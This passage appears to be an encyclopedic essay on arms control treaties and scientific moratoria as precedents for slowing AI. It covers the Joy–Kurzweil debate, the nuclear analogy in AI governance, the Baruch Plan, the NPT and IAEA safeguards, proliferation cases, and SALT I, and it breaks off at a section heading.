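# Arms Control Treaties and Scientific Moratoria as Precedents for Slowing Dangerous Technology

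## What does it mean to restrain a technology by agreement?

Governments and scientists have sometimes agreed to hold back from a technology they judged too dangerous. Governments usually do this through arms control, an agreement between states to limit the development, testing, number, possession or use of weapons. European powers, for example, outlawed exploding bullets in 1868. Scientists have more often used the moratorium, a voluntary or ordered pause in an activity while people examine its risks. In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain gene-splicing experiments. People who want to slow artificial intelligence now cite this record as evidence that societies can decide not to build something. Their critics point to the cheating, the countries that never joined and the treaties that collapsed.

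### Stages and forms

An agreement can restrict a technology at any stage from early research to use in war, and the stage determines what remains allowed. The biologists of 1974 restricted research. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, bans test explosions but does not restrict existing warheads. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers limited their production of battleships, largely to avoid a costly race, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study from the Center for a New American Security. New START, signed in 2010, limited possession by capping the number of long-range nuclear warheads that the United States and Russia could keep deployed. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 restricted only use. Its parties promised not to fight with poison gas, but several continued to make and store it.

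Some agreements act earlier still, by restricting access to the means of making a weapon. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, give the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example. Non-proliferation means preventing a weapon from spreading to states or groups that do not have it, which in the nuclear case involves controlling the underlying technology. The ban on anti-personnel mines, by contrast, prohibits its parties from making the mines but lets every country have the chemistry and metalworking needed to make them. Lamberth and Scharre note that, likewise, none of the treaties European powers signed between 1868 and 1936 on bullets, gas, aircraft, submarines and warships tried to stop the spread of the science behind these weapons.

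Restraint also takes different legal and social forms, and each reaches different people. A treaty binds states, which then have to pass laws if they want to bind companies and laboratories. A national law, such as Britain's rule against growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, applies to everyone in the country but not abroad. A funding rule applies only to those who take the money. When the US government stopped paying for certain experiments on dangerous viruses in 2014, a laboratory with private funding could lawfully have continued them. A professional norm depends on what colleagues think of someone who breaks it. A voluntary moratorium depends on much the same thing, but is meant to be temporary. States can also restrain themselves without a formal agreement. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of the United States and the Soviet Union, which both held back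 from deploying anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War on a tacit understanding.

Lamberth and Scharre think legal status makes little difference to whether an agreement works, since states broke the treaty against gas in the First World War while an informal arrangement among exporters of missile technology has had some success. They base this judgement on selected cases, and their own account of the gas case complicates it. The treaty failed partly because of its drafting, which covered gas released from projectiles, whereas Germany used canisters in its first large chlorine attack, at Ypres in 1915.

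### Joining, complying, verifying and enforcing

Arguments about whether a treaty "worked" often run together four separate things.

Joining an agreement means accepting its obligation, and states can attach conditions when they join. Before ratifying the Geneva Protocol, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would cease to bind if any one country failed to comply. A holdout is an actor that can do the restricted thing and has not joined. An agreement achieves universality when every actor that can do the restricted thing has joined.

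Compliance means doing what an agreement requires after joining it. A party can fail to comply without intending to cheat. Lamberth and Scharre describe how Britain and Germany at first confined their bombing to military targets in the Second World War, until German aircraft strayed off course in August 1940 and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and the restraint ended. Some rules are nearly impossible to keep. Maritime law required a submarine to surface and give warning before sinking a merchant ship, which exposed the submarine to gunfire from even a lightly armed ship.

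Verification means gathering evidence on whether the parties comply. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies on inspectors. For the first American–Soviet limits on nuclear missiles, each side relied on its own intelligence services. The mine ban has no formal inspections, though its parties must be open about destroying their stocks. With every method, the openness that reassures a rival about compliance can also show it where to strike, a trade-off that Lamberth and Scharre take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman.

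Enforcement is action taken against a party found in breach. There is no world police force, and in wartime enforcement has mostly meant retaliation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to a violation by the other.

The four do not always occur together. When the US Senate rejected the test-ban treaty in 1999, the United States had gone seven years without a nuclear test, so it was doing what the treaty required without having joined. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which had no inspectors, but ran a large secret weapons programme.

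### Joy's case for relinquishment and Kurzweil's reply

Much of the current argument about AI follows positions that two American technologists, Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil, set out in 2000. Joy was cofounder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Kurzweil, an inventor, had alarmed Joy with his forecasts of intelligent machines when they met at a conference in 1998.

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) singled out genetic engineering, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) and robotics. He grouped them because all three might produce things that copy themselves, such as engineered microbes or microscopic machines, whereas a bomb goes off only once. He also worried that small groups would be able to misuse the new technologies, because he expected this to require little besides knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and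 closely guarded information, and chemical and biological programmes had tended to require large facilities.

Joy proposed relinquishment, which he defined as an effort "to limit development of the technologies that are too dangerous" by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had first considered and rejected other options. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the settlers might take the problem with them. A defensive shield, such as the nanotechnological "immune system" that the engineer Eric Drexler had proposed for the biosphere, could malfunction and attack the biosphere itself.

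Joy based his hope that people could do this on the history of weapons. The United States had given up developing biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. Joy thought it did so because such weapons take enormous effort to create but very little to duplicate, so a country that develops them ends up arming its enemies. The biological and chemical weapons conventions then put the decision into treaty form, and Joy thought further successes could build a habit of giving up dangerous things. He also acknowledged failures, including the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to place nuclear work under an international agency, which the United Nations never adopted. Besides treaties, he argued that individual scientists and engineers had a duty to adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and to be ready to expose violations at personal cost.

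The precedents support Joy's argument less than he thought. The United States gave up a weapon, and the 1972 biological convention did not restrict microbiology as a science. Joy wanted restraint at the research stage, which neither of his two treaties covers. He also expected verification to build on experience with the biological convention, which has no inspectors. He did recognize part of the difficulty. He wrote that in 1945 military and commercial uses of nuclear technology were reasonably separable and radioactivity made tests easy to detect, whereas technologies that companies pursue for profit would require checks on an unprecedented scale, with some loss of privacy and trade secrets.

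In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real and that the technologies were coming, but he disputed how broad the relinquishment should be. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards smaller devices, pursued by many groups with different aims, so no one could cancel it as they would a single project. Because the benefits and risks are linked, he argued, halting bioengineering would also halt cancer treatments. In his view, any firm or country that gave up technological progress would be committing economic suicide. He also argued that banning a broad field would push the work underground, where only "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have the deadly expertise.

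This last objection has persisted the longest. Kurzweil offered no historical case for it, and its strength must depend on the technology, since a small laboratory is easier to hide than a uranium enrichment plant. But it is a particular problem for Joy, who maintained that the new dangers require no large facilities or rare materials. If he was right, a ban on them would be among the hardest to enforce.

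Kurzweil's alternative was "fine-grained" relinquishment. His main example was a guideline proposed by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler founded. It asked nanotechnologists not to make physical entities that could replicate in a natural environment. A second rule would forbid replicators that carry their own copying instructions, so that each would have to fetch them from a secure central server. Kurzweil also wanted regulation and technical defences, and he was encouraged by the example of computer viruses, whose damage he put at less than 0.1 percent of the benefit people get from computers and networks. The comparison is weak because programmers survived each outbreak and could use what they learned to improve their defences, while Joy feared a first outbreak that would leave no chance to try again.

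The physicist Freeman Dyson also debated Joy, and *Weapons and Hope* in Issues in Science and Technology summarises his answer. Dyson thought the danger lay in the applications of knowledge, not in knowledge itself. He pointed out that biologists had assessed the hazards of the new genetics and forgone some uses of it without curbing the science. He also faulted Joy for weighing only the risks, when nobody can predict either the risks or the benefits of a major discovery at an early stage, and he advised dealing with dangers as they emerge. His account of what the biologists did fits a narrow and temporary restraint better than the broad one Joy proposed. His general advice assumes that dangers will emerge slowly enough for people to deal with them.

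Kurzweil and Joy, the two original disputants, later found some common ground. In 2005 they wrote together in the *New York Times* to object to the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome. Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil, Joy protest risky natural nanomachine recipe publication* quotes their call for international agreements by scientific organisations to limit such publications. These agreements would be a fine-grained form of relinquishment, restricting the release of one kind of recipe.

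The disagreement over breadth returned with AI. In March 2023 more than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month moratorium on developing AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model (Kahn, 2023, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*). Kurzweil did not sign. He called that criterion too vague to be practical and warned that those who agreed to pause might fall far behind companies or nations that did not (Kurzweil, 2023, *My opinion on delaying AI development for large language models*). These competitors would be working lawfully and in the open, unlike the terrorists working in secret whom he had worried about in 2000.

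### The nuclear analogy in writing on AI

Joy drew on biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, but researchers on AI governance have relied heavily on the nuclear case. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that examine nuclear history, strategy or institutions to draw lessons for AI. Hatz sorted them into four problem areas.

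Some studies examine the early development of a transformative technology by going back to the 1930s and 1940s, when physicists first saw that an atomic bomb was possible and governments first discussed controlling it. Toby Ord, for instance, notes that Soviet spies penetrated the wartime bomb project despite its security, and concludes that AI developers should not delay safety work because they believe secrecy will keep rivals from catching up.

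A second area is international security and strategy. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side attacks because both would perish. In their version, "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state would hold back from using AI to seek dominance because its rivals could sabotage the infrastructure behind it. Eoghan Stafford and colleagues model a race between rivals and find that investment in safety can raise the overall risk by encouraging them to deploy less mature systems sooner.

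The third area, international institutions and agreements, includes the many proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Most of the analyses Hatz read stress the limits of that model. The fourth area is safety regulation within a country, which draws lessons from the nuclear power industry. One proposal would have AI developers show in advance that certain risks stay below a set threshold, and another would borrow from the law on who pays after a reactor accident. Hatz finds this last group of writers fairly optimistic.

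Critics reply that software used across the whole economy, and built mostly by private firms, is too unlike a bomb for these precedents to help. Hatz answers that the nuclear analogy has three uses that do not depend on close similarity. First, nuclear strategy provides concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help analysts describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. One study attributes the failure of the Baruch Plan to the Soviet view that it would cement American dominance, and infers that rivals will refuse any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. Third, the history makes ambitious proposals more respectable, because serious people once proposed to the great powers an international monopoly over dangerous nuclear activities.

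The claim is sound, with two reservations. First, Hatz left out works that discuss the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that make no recommendations for AI, so the 43 she included favour authors who already thought the comparison worth making. Second, the warnings depend on similarity more than she suggests. If AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for a success to carry over, a failure may not carry over either. The Baruch Plan, for example, failed because of early Cold War mistrust as well as its terms. None of the three uses supports the inference that advocates of a pause most want to draw, that restraint worked before and could work again. That inference requires the cases to be alike in the respects that made restraint possible. Among the works under review, Ord acknowledges that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe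 that they are reasoning from a single case.

### Questions for any precedent

Anyone who offers a treaty or a moratorium as a model for AI should therefore be able to say what it restrained and at which stage, how long it lasted, who stayed out, who cheated, and whether the others found out. The stage matters because a ban on using a weapon is poor evidence that states would stop research on one. CNAS counts some agreements as successful for a period, until a change in technology or politics led to their collapse. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, whom CNAS quotes, doubts that anyone could call a ban successful if the vast majority of states ratified it but the makers and users of the weapon did not. Few agreements have had no violations, and CNAS names the chemical and biological weapons bans among those that were violated.

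The value of a precedent also depends on how much security and other benefits its parties gave up. CNAS observes that most successful bans concern weapons that are not particularly effective. The ban on permanently blinding lasers has held so far, but armies gave up little by agreeing to it because they could still use lasers that dazzle an enemy temporarily. Kurzweil argued against both Joy and the 2023 letter that restraint would mean giving up very large benefits, above all in medicine. If he is right, a ban that required almost no sacrifice is weak evidence that states or companies would accept such a large one.

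## Did treaties stop nuclear weapons from spreading?

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States made the first proposal to control nuclear weapons. It was the only country that had atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if other countries would place their dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The offer failed. The treaty that governments agreed on 22 years later required much less of the countries that already had the bomb, and nearly every state has joined it.

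### The Baruch Plan

The American offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a State Department study from March 1946. A panel that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote most of it. The panel assumed that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed that a United Nations body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium mines and the plants that turned uranium into bomb material. Countries could still run power stations and do peaceful research under licence. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no single country would end up with most of them if the arrangement collapsed.

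President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the policy to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), proposed that the authority own or manage every nuclear activity "potentially dangerous to world security". The authority alone would have the right to research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it could recognise misuse only if it knew more than anyone else. The monopoly would also simplify inspection, because if only the authority could lawfully run a certain kind of plant, finding one in anyone else's hands would prove a violation without any argument about the plant's purpose.

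Baruch revised the original scheme to leave more of the mining and refining to private firms. He also made it much tougher on violators, calling for swift punishment that no great power could veto in the UN Security Council. He justified this by the short warning time. A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb, but one that seized a plant belonging to the authority might need 12 months or less. Analysts now call this interval breakout time, meaning the time an actor needs to obtain what an agreement forbids after deciding to break or leave the agreement.

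The plan would have taken effect in stages. An early task was to survey the world's uranium and thorium, including the Soviet Union's. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its know-how only once the system of control was working. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned the Soviet secrets and then abandoned the process with its own bombs intact. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, objected to this sequence at the time. He argued that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

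Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered Baruch's speech five days later with a plan that put disarmament first. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report from that June, countries would outlaw atomic weapons, destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six. Only the United States had any stocks, so it would have disarmed before anyone knew what the Soviet Union was building. In July, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko told a UN committee that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

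The Soviet position then softened. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, publicly condemned the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly, but soon afterwards obtained Stalin's approval to propose permanent international inspection (David Holloway, *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Wilson Center). By December Gromyko also accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote, but he still refused to give up the veto over punishment. On 30 December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A *New York Herald Tribune* dispatch called the vote a triumph for the American plan (Kihss 1946, *1946: Creating the Postwar World*). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and by early 1947 the plan had failed (US Department of Energy,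 *international control*). The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. They think the veto, on which Baruch spent so much effort, hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. The trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe was a deeper obstacle, since thorough inspections would also have shown the Americans what to bomb. American support was weak too. Officials wanted the bomb to offset the larger Soviet army in Europe, and many expected to keep their monopoly for years because they believed the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and precision industry. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the two governments were already quarrelling over Poland, Germany and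 Iran.

Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up making his own bomb. This is one man's recollection, and Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians know less about Soviet decisions than American ones. But if Gromyko was right, Stalin would have refused a fairer plan too. His refusal of the plan is therefore weak evidence for the lesson in Hatz's review that rivals refuse any deal that locks in one country's lead.

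### The bargain of 1968

In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest step, an agency that would spread peaceful nuclear technology while guarding against its military use. This became the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. Röhrlich points out in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower had other motives, including a wish to shift public attention from the atom's military uses to its peaceful ones. The bomb spread to Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964.

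The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which are the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept International Atomic Energy Agency checks on their nuclear material.

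In exchange, the treaty recognises the right of states without weapons to peaceful nuclear technology, and commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an end to the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline for doing so. A party may withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Boudreaux and colleagues, in a study that Hatz reviews, argue that the great powers could agree to this after failing in 1946 because by the 1960s each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from anyone else. The treaty also required far less of them. Baruch's plan would have required the United States to disarm, whereas the 1968 treaty let it keep its arsenal and placed the immediate burden on countries that had none.

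About 190 states have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including France and China, which both joined in 1992. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely. Israel, India and Pakistan have never joined, and neither has South Sudan, which became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme. India tested a device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. Israel, India and Pakistan did not violate the treaty, because they were never parties to it. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967, so these three could join now only by giving up their weapons.

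### How inspectors check

Under safeguards, the IAEA's system of inspections and material accounting, a state without nuclear weapons first declares all the nuclear material on its territory and gives the agency the design of every plant that handles it.

The state then has to keep accounts of the material, rather as a shop does of its stock. Operators measure what enters and leaves each part of a plant, and from time to time they measure everything inside. The agency compares the result with what the records predict:

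*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

The gap between the recorded and measured amounts of nuclear material is seldom exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in the pipes. Inspectors must judge whether the gap is larger than these effects would explain. This is fairly easy at a power station, where they can count whole fuel assemblies, but much harder at a large reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid to extract the plutonium. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the total measurement error is 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kg.

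Inspectors visit the plant, check its records against what the state reported, and take their own measurements and samples. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals help them tell whether anyone has moved or opened a container.

The agency also needs to know how large a loss would be dangerous. It measures this in significant quantities. One significant quantity is roughly the amount of material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb, set at 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb possible, forms only 0.7 percent of natural uranium. Enrichment raises that share, and the agency counts uranium as highly enriched at 20 percent or more. The 8 kg and 25 kg thresholds allow for some waste in manufacture, but they are not cautious, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6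 kg of plutonium. The measurement error in the reprocessing example above would be ten significant quantities.

Detecting missing nuclear material is useful only if it happens before the bomb is ready, so the agency aims to detect a loss within a time limit based on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. The limit has traditionally been one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for such material inside used fuel, and a year for natural or low-enriched uranium.

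If the IAEA's Board of Governors finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it can report the state to the Security Council, but the IAEA cannot itself force the state to comply. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can still veto enforcement in the Council, a problem Baruch wanted to remove in 1946.

### Iraq

Iraq joined the treaty in 1969, and throughout the 1980s inspectors found its declared material in order. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it feared would produce plutonium for weapons. Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Its engineers built electromagnetic separators, which the American wartime bomb project had also used, and worked on centrifuges and weapon design. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha, a complex that inspectors visited regularly, but in buildings where Iraq had declared no nuclear material. After invading Kuwait in August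 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to make a bomb from its safeguarded reactor fuel, but the Gulf War stopped it.

Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme. The Security Council's ceasefire terms gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. That June they caught up with a truck convoy carrying separators away from a military site and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. After Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in 1995, Iraq revealed more about the crash effort. Inspectors removed or destroyed the main parts of the programme during the 1990s.

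The discovery showed that accounting for declared material was little help against a state that built separate, undeclared plants. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which requires states that sign it to also declare uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and some research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. Röhrlich observes that governments have adopted the instruments they were willing to accept, not always the most foolproof ones. The protocol fits her description because a state with something to hide can decline to sign.

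In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies disregarded this finding and invaded later that month, partly on the claim that Iraq had revived the programme. Their own searches afterwards confirmed the inspectors' finding.

### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single operation. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon complex, and the mix of isotopes indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once. American satellite photographs also showed two sites that appeared to hold undeclared nuclear waste. When the agency asked to inspect them in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

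In 1993 North Korea suspended its notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant in exchange for promised fuel oil and two power reactors less suited to making bomb material. The freeze lasted eight years. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of having a second, secret programme to enrich uranium. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the treaty, claiming that it had to wait only one more day because it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

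Inspectors detected the false declaration before North Korea had tested a nuclear device, so the main failure was in enforcement. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions over the programme only in 2006, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. Its legal position remains unsettled because the other parties have never formally agreed that it left the treaty.

### Iran

Iran was one of the treaty's original members. In August 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz and a plant at Arak to make heavy water, which some reactors use to produce plutonium. Inspectors then learned that Iran had hidden nuclear material and experiments from them for about 18 years. It had also bought centrifuge technology from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. The IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions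 followed. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France disclosed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. The IAEA later concluded that Iran had run an organised effort towards a weapon until 2003 and had continued some of the work until 2009.

Iran maintained that enrichment was its right as a party to the treaty. Enrichment is dual-use because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or, if they run for longer, bomb material. Röhrlich notes that most proliferation crises have been about where peaceful use ends. The treaty does not settle that question, so diplomats had to negotiate a limit for Iran.

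In July 2015, Iran reached a deal with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years, to keep only a small stock of enriched uranium and to remove about two thirds of its installed centrifuges. It also accepted the Additional Protocol provisionally. In exchange, it got relief from sanctions. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

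In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal and restored American sanctions. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. At the time, inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the nuclear limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later, and in 2021 it started enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent typical of weapons. By June 2025 it had about 440 kg of this material, containing some 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

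On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, and the United States bombed Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan on 22 June. Iran then suspended its cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 percent. UN sanctions returned in September. Another war and further talks followed in 2026.

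In 1946 Soviet officials feared that inspection would prepare the way for an attack. Iran's experience gives that fear some support, since the attackers struck plants that were under safeguards. But spies and exiles had exposed Natanz and Fordow before the inspectors arrived, so secrecy would not necessarily have protected the plants. The aftermath also counts against bombing as a substitute for inspection, because the strikes damaged the plants but left the agency knowing less about the most dangerous material.

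### South Africa

South Africa built its bombs outside the treaty and disarmed before joining it. During the 1970s and 1980s it enriched uranium in a plant that was not under safeguards, and it completed six simple weapons. President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme after taking office in 1989. Workers took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not publicly reveal the weapons until March 1993.

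Inspectors then checked South Africa's account of its past weapons program by comparing the enrichment plant's old operating records with the uranium that remained, interviewing staff and visiting the former weapons sites. They concluded that the amounts of uranium were consistent with the account. They could check it because the government opened its records and let them go where they asked, which neither Iraq nor North Korea had done willingly.

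The treaty gave South Africa a way to prove its disarmament and return to normal nuclear trade. It is harder to credit the treaty with the decision to disarm. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending and white rule was nearing its end, so the government had less use for a deterrent and may not have wanted its successors to inherit one. South Africa is the only country to have built a nuclear arsenal and given it up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union.

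### Nine nuclear states and the 2026 Review Conference

Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the five that the treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In January 2025 they had 12,241 warheads, about 90 percent of them American or Russian, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). North Korea is the only country to have joined the treaty as a state without weapons and then built them. The treaty's members therefore have a strong record, but scholars disagree about how much of their restraint the treaty caused.

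The parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) meet about every five years to review it. They last agreed on a final document in 2010, as Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) records. Disputes prevented agreement in 2015, over a proposed zone free of weapons of mass destruction in the Middle East, and in 2022, over Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.

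The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without agreement, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), much of the disagreement was over one paragraph stating that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded plants. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided not to put the text forward, so no state formally blocked it.

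Accounts differ on whether Iran alone caused the conference to fail. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks a single regional dispute, over Iran, deadlocked it, as other regional disputes had in 2015 and 2022, and argues that these meetings should not focus on regional issues. Viet named the Iran paragraph as a very important reason for the failure but also mentioned difficulties with other sections. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still saw divisions over all three parts of the original bargain: disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The drafting history also suggests that the trouble was wider than Iran, because negotiators had already removed any expression of concern about North Korea's programme to save the text and still did not reach consensus.

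Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the regime. But the treaty's obligations do not depend on a final document, and no party withdrew after the failures of 2015 and 2022. The damage is more likely to come from the unfulfilled promise of disarmament, which the states without nuclear weapons have been waiting on since 1970. Geo News reported that the negotiators had dropped another passage from the draft, which called on the United States and Russia to start negotiating a successor to New START. That treaty, the last one limiting their arsenals, had expired in February.

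## What did the American–Soviet arms treaties limit, and why did they end?

The American–Soviet agreements that ended with New START began in 1972. Most of them covered strategic weapons, which are the silo-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and heavy bombers that can reach the other country's homeland. The first agreement on these weapons capped what satellites could count, mainly silos and submarine launch tubes, but let both sides put more warheads on each missile. Inspectors later gained access to bases and factories, which made tighter limits on warheads practical. The agreements on missile defences, medium-range missiles and strategic forces all eventually ended without replacement.

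### SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in November 1969. On 26 May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow. One, the Interim Agreement, usually called SALT I, froze the number of missile launchers for five years. A launcher is the silo or submarine tube, not the missile inside it. The United States kept its 1,054 silos and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side could add submarine tubes, but only by scrapping an older launcher for each new tube. The United States could go from 656 tubes to 710, and the Soviet Union from 740 to 950.

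The American ceilings were lower, but officials in Washington thought they had a good agreement. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes from the month of the signing, gives as reasons that the United States had no plans to build more land-based launchers and that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year. The notes acknowledge that the Soviets may never have intended to exceed their existing number of land-based missiles. The freeze on silos therefore constrained the United States very little, and it may not have constrained the Soviet Union much either.

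The competition moved to what SALT I left out. The agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. In 1970, the United States had begun deploying missiles that carried several warheads, each aimed at a different target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). Under SALT I, a silo holding a three-warhead missile counted the same as a silo holding a single-warhead missile. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s, and the Soviet total grew faster.

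Some American officials had wanted to prevent this. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the Nixon administration's policy, describes how State Department officials who supported a MIRV ban lost to opponents in the White House and the Pentagon. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger hoped to use the American lead in the technology to regain nuclear superiority, but they misjudged how quickly the Soviet Union would develop its own MIRVs. Soviet land-based missiles were also larger, so they could eventually carry more warheads than American ones.

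Putting multiple warheads on each missile made striking first more tempting. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, each in its own silo, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With single-warhead missiles, the attacker could fire all 1,000 and destroy only 500 silos. With ten warheads on each missile, it could threaten all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. Each side would then have reason to fire early in a crisis, for fear of losing its missiles on the ground.

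The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited missile defences, on the reasoning that if one country built a shield, the other would build more missiles to get through it. According to *SALT Treaties*, it had no end date and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptor launchers at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site each. The United States closed its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, while the Soviet Union kept one around Moscow.

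### Satellites and the Krasnoyarsk radar

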